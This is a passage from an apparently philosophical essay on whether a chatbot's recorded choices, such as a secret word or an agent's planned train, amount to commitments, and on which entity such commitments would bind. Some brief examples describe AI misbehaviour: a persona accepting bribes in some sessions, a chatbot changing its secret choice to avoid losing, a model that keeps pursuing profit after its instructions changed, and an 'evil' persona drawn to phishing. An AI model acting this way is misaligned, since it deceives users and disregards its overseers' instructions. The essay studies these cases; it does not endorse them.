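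Experiments on goals and stories suggest that results would depend on the kind of entry. Menon and colleagues' newer models kept to an assigned goal when they worked alone. But Ma and colleagues' film narrators often contradicted established facts, including some they had invented, which is closer to what Mira does when she fills a gap. Neither experiment measured a trait such as bluntness. A goal may also be easier to keep to than a manner, because an agent can more easily check a purchase against "maximise profit" than a sentence against "does not flatter".

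### How much has to be fixed

No file could settle every question about Mira, so a complete description can't be the standard. It is useful to think of her as many possible characters when regenerated replies to the same question differ in ways that matter to the person asking. If Mira gives the same cautious loan advice in 50 sessions out of 50, the person asking learns nothing from hearing that other Miras were possible. But someone who relies on her to refuse a bribe, and finds that she accepts in 3 sessions out of 50, has good reason to think of her as a range of characters on that point.

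By this standard, a note can fix a character as it fixes an object, but one trait at a time. The entry for each trait has to meet the same four conditions as the entry for the elephant.

People leave most of their choices partly open too. A player who thinks of "a dog" may not have thought of a breed, and will decide whether it fits under a desk only when asked. Someone who resolves to be more blunt has not yet decided what to say to a grieving man. Shanahan says that people, by contrast, have a stable self at the core, which we take for granted. That may be true, but we have different evidence for the two cases. A user can return Mira to the moment before her answer and ask again fifty times. Nobody can do this with a person, so nobody knows how often the person would have answered differently.

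## Is a recorded choice a commitment, and who is bound by it?

People call only some choices commitments, although nobody can replay a person's life to find out how settled each choice was. A woman who orders soup has made a choice, but if she tells a friend that she will be at the theatre at eight, she has also made a commitment. Philosophers disagree about what the promise adds, and so about whether a chatbot that writes "elephant" in its notes has made a commitment or only stored a word.

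The least demanding answer is the deflationary one, that twenty questions needs only a fixed value that all the answers are consistent with. The four minimal conditions for a commitment roughly express this idea. A Wordle program meets them because it draws a word before the first guess, stores it, colours every guess accordingly and never changes the word. Most people would hesitate to call the program committed to its word, but a deflationist can reply that the game would go no better if it were.

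That answer is convincing for Wordle, because the program can only apply its word. A chatbot can overrule or rewrite its note, so whether it has committed itself may depend on how it treats the note when there is a reason not to follow it.

### Intentions inferred from behaviour

Some philosophers would attribute a real intention to the chatbot even in a game this simple. Dennett's test for beliefs and desires, which Keeling and Street relied on, belongs to a view called interpretationism that also covers intentions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to models that refer to something new, and finds that beliefs, desires and intentions explain the behaviour more easily than implementation details do. The same explanation seems to fit a chatbot that gives twenty answers true of an elephant and then names an elephant.

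A chatbot that improvises without contradicting itself also looks as if it has committed to an object, at least until someone copies the conversation and gets two different objects. Interpretationists therefore have to consider what a chatbot would do in other copies of the conversation, not only what it did in one game.

The view also risks implying that almost everything has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a thermometer, along with Dennett's reply that a system has beliefs and desires only if they explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. By that test, the Wordle program has no intentions, since a few lines of code explain everything it does, but the chatbot may well have some. *AI Wellbeing* also discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that an artificial system would need experiences to be a clear case of a believer.

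*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers, 2025) sidesteps this dispute with the notion of a quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as showing the belief, and Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap", because a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them too. Congdon complains that the notion therefore reveals little about language models in particular. The complaint is fair when applied to a theory of minds, but a deflationist would ask only that the chatbot have a quasi-commitment to an elephant.

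### Intentions that settle a question

The philosopher Michael Bratman asks for more. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he says that an intention about the future controls what a person does when the time comes, resists reconsideration in the meantime, and serves as a starting point for further reasoning. Suppose an agent that manages a man's diary writes "Friday: 9:10 train to Leeds" in its state file. If the entry works as an intention, the agent buys the ticket and stops comparing trains. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman says that plans also raise new problems and limit the solutions. In this case, the agent has to get the man to the station, and it can rule out a taxi that would arrive at 9:15.

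Secretly choosing an elephant in twenty questions leaves a model almost nothing to plan, so the game barely tests this part of the account. It does test resistance to reconsideration, which is harder for a model than for a person. Each time the model reads its file, it could choose again which train to take, and only a tendency to treat the entry as settled keeps it from doing so.

Bratman thinks people rely on something similar, mostly following habits about when to reconsider rather than deciding afresh each time. These habits help because people have limited time and need to coordinate with one another. Training could give a model such habits. To test for them, a researcher could show the agent a train slightly cheaper than the 9:10 in some runs and news of a strike in others. The agent has no settled intention if it replans for the trivial saving, and it is too rigid if it ignores the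 strike, much as Qwen3-235B was when it kept pursuing profit in the investment simulation after its instructions changed.

Something like a short-lived intention also forms inside the network. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A pattern for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin say the pattern has essential functions of an intention, since it formed before the action, guided it and brought about the outcome it represented. But the pattern had to last for only one line and, like other unwritten patterns, it can't hold a run-specific choice.

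### Being answerable to someone

A promise gives another person a claim on whoever made it. The friend at the theatre can complain if the woman doesn't come, and can release her if the play is sold out. Robert Brandom extends this idea to ordinary statements. As Rodney explains in *The Space of Reasons*, someone who asserts something undertakes a commitment and becomes answerable for it, in a practice where people give and ask for reasons. On this account, a parrot trained to squawk "it's raining" whenever it rains asserts nothing, and neither does a recording.

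On a social account of this kind, writing the note doesn't commit the chatbot to anything, because the player cannot see it. The player can hold the chatbot to its statement that it has thought of an object, and to the rules of the game. A chatbot with no notes takes on the same commitment when it makes that statement, and breaks it immediately because it has no object. On the deflationary account, this chatbot has no commitment, for the same reason. On the social account, a chatbot that writes "elephant" in a file and tells nobody has a fixed value but no commitment to anyone.

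The social account seems right about why a player who discovers the improvisation feels cheated, but it is less clear that a chatbot can make a commitment at all. Some philosophers hold that only a speaker whom others can sanction can make assertions, because assertion belongs to a social practice with rules. A player can point out a contradiction and get an apology, but the chatbot loses nothing by it. A note like the one about Mira's condescension might change how an agent behaves afterwards. The two sides would dispute whether that is a sanction or only a change in the model's input.

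*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that most philosophers who have worked on the problem assign responsibility for a chatbot's statements to its owners, who act as its proxies. The paper disagrees, arguing that people cannot make sense of talking to a chatbot without attributing its statements to the chatbot itself. It says one must therefore either broaden the notion of responsibility or conclude that a chatbot's output isn't real speech, and it favours the first option. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position, treating chatbots as "proto-assertors".

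How well the proxy solution works depends on the statement. If a hotel's chatbot tells a guest it will hold a room until midnight, the guest will reasonably expect the hotel to hold it. If the same chatbot says it has thought of an animal, the hotel hasn't chosen one, so it would be odd to accuse the manager of changing the choice if the chatbot later names a different animal. The manager might still owe guests a chatbot that doesn't make false statements about itself.

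### Otto's notebook

A chatbot that can commit to a choice still has to look it up in a file, and the file may seem too separate from the chatbot for the choice to count as its own. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a mind can include things outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

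Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, whose brain is in the same state as Otto's but whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street. He would go to 51st Street, and they conclude that his belief differs from Otto's. The swap test changes a model's note in the same way. If the model's answers follow the change, the note affects its behaviour as the notebook affects Otto's.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions for such a notebook, which Agent Communications Vault's *The Extended Mind*, a set of online notes on the paper, lists as constancy, accessibility, automatic endorsement and prior endorsement. A model that reads its own notes meets them unevenly:

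| Condition | Otto | A model with a state file |
|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Carries the notebook everywhere | Holds if the program provides the same file in every session |
| Accessibility | Can look things up easily | Holds if the file loads automatically; otherwise the model has to open it |
| Automatic endorsement | Trusts what he reads | Often holds, but the model may weigh the entry against other instructions |
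| Prior endorsement | Accepted the information before writing it down | Holds if an earlier run of the same agent wrote the entry; fails if someone else did |

Occasionally losing a file would not rule out counting it as part of the model's mind. Clark and Chalmers note that brains also lose abilities through injury, and temporarily in sleep or drunkenness, so they require only that the resource is generally there when needed. The more important difference is that Otto without his notebook still has a body, habits and many memories, while a model without its context is left with its parameters, which contain nothing about Monday's game.

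Critics of the extended mind object that Otto perceives his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. A note does reach a model by the same route as a stranger's message, and Hao and colleagues' case study suggests that a model may treat text as its own thought in one place and as someone else's in another. But a model's own earlier replies also reach it as text in the context, so it has no private way of remembering that would make the note inferior. Critics also object that ink, unlike thought, gets its meaning from its readers. If that objection applies to a model's note, it probably applies equally to the model's replies and hidden reasoning.

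Another objection is that Otto, rather than his notebook, controls the decision to go to the museum. The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes the original argument's claim that processing outside the brain can be part of a mind from its claim that particular beliefs can be located there, which she finds more contentious. Even if both claims are true, Clark and Chalmers start with a person and extend his mind to include his notebook. It is unclear what in a chatbot would correspond to Otto, because the computation that wrote the note ended when the reply did.

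### Model, copy, conversation or system

Shanahan lists several things that a chatbot's "I" might refer to: the underlying model, all the copies of the model currently running, the copy serving this user, or the model together with the stored state of this conversation. The recorded choice of "elephant" could bind any of these.

Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A person could play thirty games of twenty questions by post and remember all thirty objects, so the number of games is not itself a difficulty. But a model playing one game has no access to the objects chosen in the others. All the games share the model's parameters, which don't store the object chosen in each game.

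A single running copy is no better a candidate for what is bound if "copy" means a piece of hardware. Successive turns may run in different data centres, so a commitment that bound one machine could lapse at the second question. Chalmers therefore identifies the chatbot with a thread, a series of copies each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart although machines around the world store and display it. The comparison works well for storing an object, but it also suggests that storing a choice may not be enough to commit to it, because a cart can hold an item for weeks without creating any obligation to supply it.

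Birch objects, as the comparison with two doctors illustrated, that the transcript and the similarity of the models are too weak a connection for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply by pointing to attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw information from earlier tokens as it processes a new one. In Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 separate links into the 101st token (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, each reading 100 earlier positions). These links carry forward, among other things, the plan to end on "rabbit".

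The links are rich, but Beckmann and Butlin also explain that a new server usually rebuilds them by processing the transcript again with the same model. The transcript and the model are the two things Birch said were present. The disagreement is therefore over whether states a server can rebuild so reliably count as psychological continuity, which the number of links doesn't settle.

If a different model takes over, the rebuilt states differ, and Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the second line might now end in "habit" instead of "rabbit". They conclude that a conversation with two models probably contains two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers would count one thread. A written choice supports Chalmers's view, because a plain note can pass the choice of an elephant to the new model, whether or not a mind persists. The new model gets no trace of an unwritten plan for "rabbit".

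Congdon thinks that threads, if they exist at all, last for only about one token each, because two different models could take turns producing single tokens and still give a coherent reply. Nothing that brief could keep a promise, so on his view a commitment would have to belong to something larger than whatever produces the text.

Chalmers's thread is too short in another way. In the game over two days, Tuesday's session received a file and none of Monday's conversation, so by his definition a new thread began, although the game was the same. If the definition allowed a file to connect two threads, a rival company's model that read the file would also continue Monday's thread. The whole system (the model, the program and its files) is the only candidate on the list that clearly lasts from the first question to the last. But a developer can replace every part of it, and it isn't obvious that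 we can blame a system for anything.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose views on which a stable persona helps determine the boundaries between minds. They cite Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks its preferences. In the default assistant, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model takes on an "evil" persona, the same direction responds strongly to phishing.

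Suppose a player talks the chatbot into playing a villain halfway through the game. Little changes on the deflationary and social accounts, because the file still records the elephant and the player can still expect answers about it. The change matters more on Bratman's account, because a plan depends on what the planner values. If the assistant had recorded a plan to save its user money, a villain might read the same entry and see no reason to carry it out.

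### Three test cases

The accounts agree about an agent that writes its own note, reads it a moment later and obeys it, as long as it has told someone about the choice. They come apart when a different copy reads the note, when someone alters it, and when the agent has a good reason to abandon it:

| Case | Deflationary account | Bratman's account | Social account | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
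| One copy follows another's note | Commitment kept | Kept, if both copies belong to one planner | Kept, if the player is dealing with the whole system | Kept |
| Someone changes "elephant" to "teapot" | The answers obey a new value | The teapot works like an intention that the agent never formed | The agent still owes answers about an elephant | The elephant was the choice, and the agent is not to blame |
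| The agent drops its choice for a good reason | Allowed, but so is dropping it for a bad one | Allowed if the reason is strong enough to reopen the question | Allowed if the people relying on it agree, or have an excuse they can accept | Allowed, with notice to anyone affected |

A copy of a chatbot that acts on another copy's note is like a night receptionist who honours a colleague's booking. She keeps the hotel's commitment whether or not she formed the intention herself. The social account fits this case well, provided that the guest was dealing with the hotel, or the user with the system. The deflationary account reaches the same verdict without assuming anything about who wrote the note.

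If the second copy is a separate agent, it carries out someone else's plan when it follows the note, but the reasons Bratman's account gives for sticking to a plan mostly still apply. Tuesday's copy saves the effort of choosing again and stays consistent with what the player already knows. Bratman also describes plans as helping people organise with one another as well as over time. Whose plan it is matters mainly when the copy has to decide whether to revise the note, since a person may drop her own plan more freely than a colleague's.

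Suppose someone changes the chatbot's note from "elephant" to "teapot" before the first question. The game still runs perfectly, so a deflationist who asks only for a fixed value has no objection. The fuller version with four conditions does better because it rules out changes that the chatbot did not decide on. Most people would say that the chatbot thought of an elephant and that somebody tampered with its notes.

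If a prankster changes the address in Otto's notebook to 51st Street, Otto will act on it, but the condition of prior endorsement keeps it from being his belief because he never endorsed it. Clark and Chalmers call this condition arguable, however, and wonder whether a person could acquire beliefs through tampering with memory. Without the condition, the teapot becomes the chatbot's own choice as soon as it reads the note.

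The social account gives the clearest result if the chatbot has published a hash of "elephant" and someone then changes the choice in its file to "teapot". When the chatbot reveals "teapot" at the end, the hash doesn't match, and the player is right to complain that the chatbot has failed to keep its commitment. The tampering excuses the chatbot, though, and a player who altered the file herself has no complaint. If the choice binds the whole system, someone also has to say who may edit the file on the system's behalf. An edit by the operator could count as the system changing its choice, while the same edit by an intruder would be an attack.

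If a strike cancels the 9:10 to Leeds, the agent should drop its plan to send the man to the platform, and all the accounts can allow this. The deflationary account allows too much, though, because the four conditions permit any deliberate revision. A chatbot that deliberately changed its elephant to a hippopotamus because the player was about to win would meet them, but most people would call that cheating. Bratman's account can distinguish the two cases, because the strike defeats the purpose of the plan, while the player being about to win is no reason to reconsider a choice that the rules have fixed.

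It is less clear what an agent should do when reopening a question would help a little. Bratman defends good habits of reconsideration in people, but he doesn't think a good habit is enough by itself to justify clinging to a plan. He has conjectured that designers of artificial planners may have less need of this limit. An agent built without it might keep its plan to take the 9:10 when a slightly better train appeared, because agents that keep their plans do better overall. Someone watching could reasonably find it rigid.

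The social account adds a duty that Bratman's leaves out. If the agent has told a colleague in Leeds that the man will arrive on the 9:10, the strike excuses the missed train, but the agent must still tell the colleague. If nobody knew of the plan, the agent can drop it without wronging anyone. Ordinary judgement agrees in both cases. The accounts conflict when the agent finds a more convenient train after the colleague has arranged to meet the 9:10. Convenience might be reason enough to revise a private plan, but here the colleague has a say in the change.

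The next copy of the agent can respect that difference only if the file records it. If the entry is only "9:10 train to Leeds", the copy has to guess. Adding "Priya is meeting it, so ask her before changing" gives the copy the reason for keeping the choice and the name of the person it would have to answer to.
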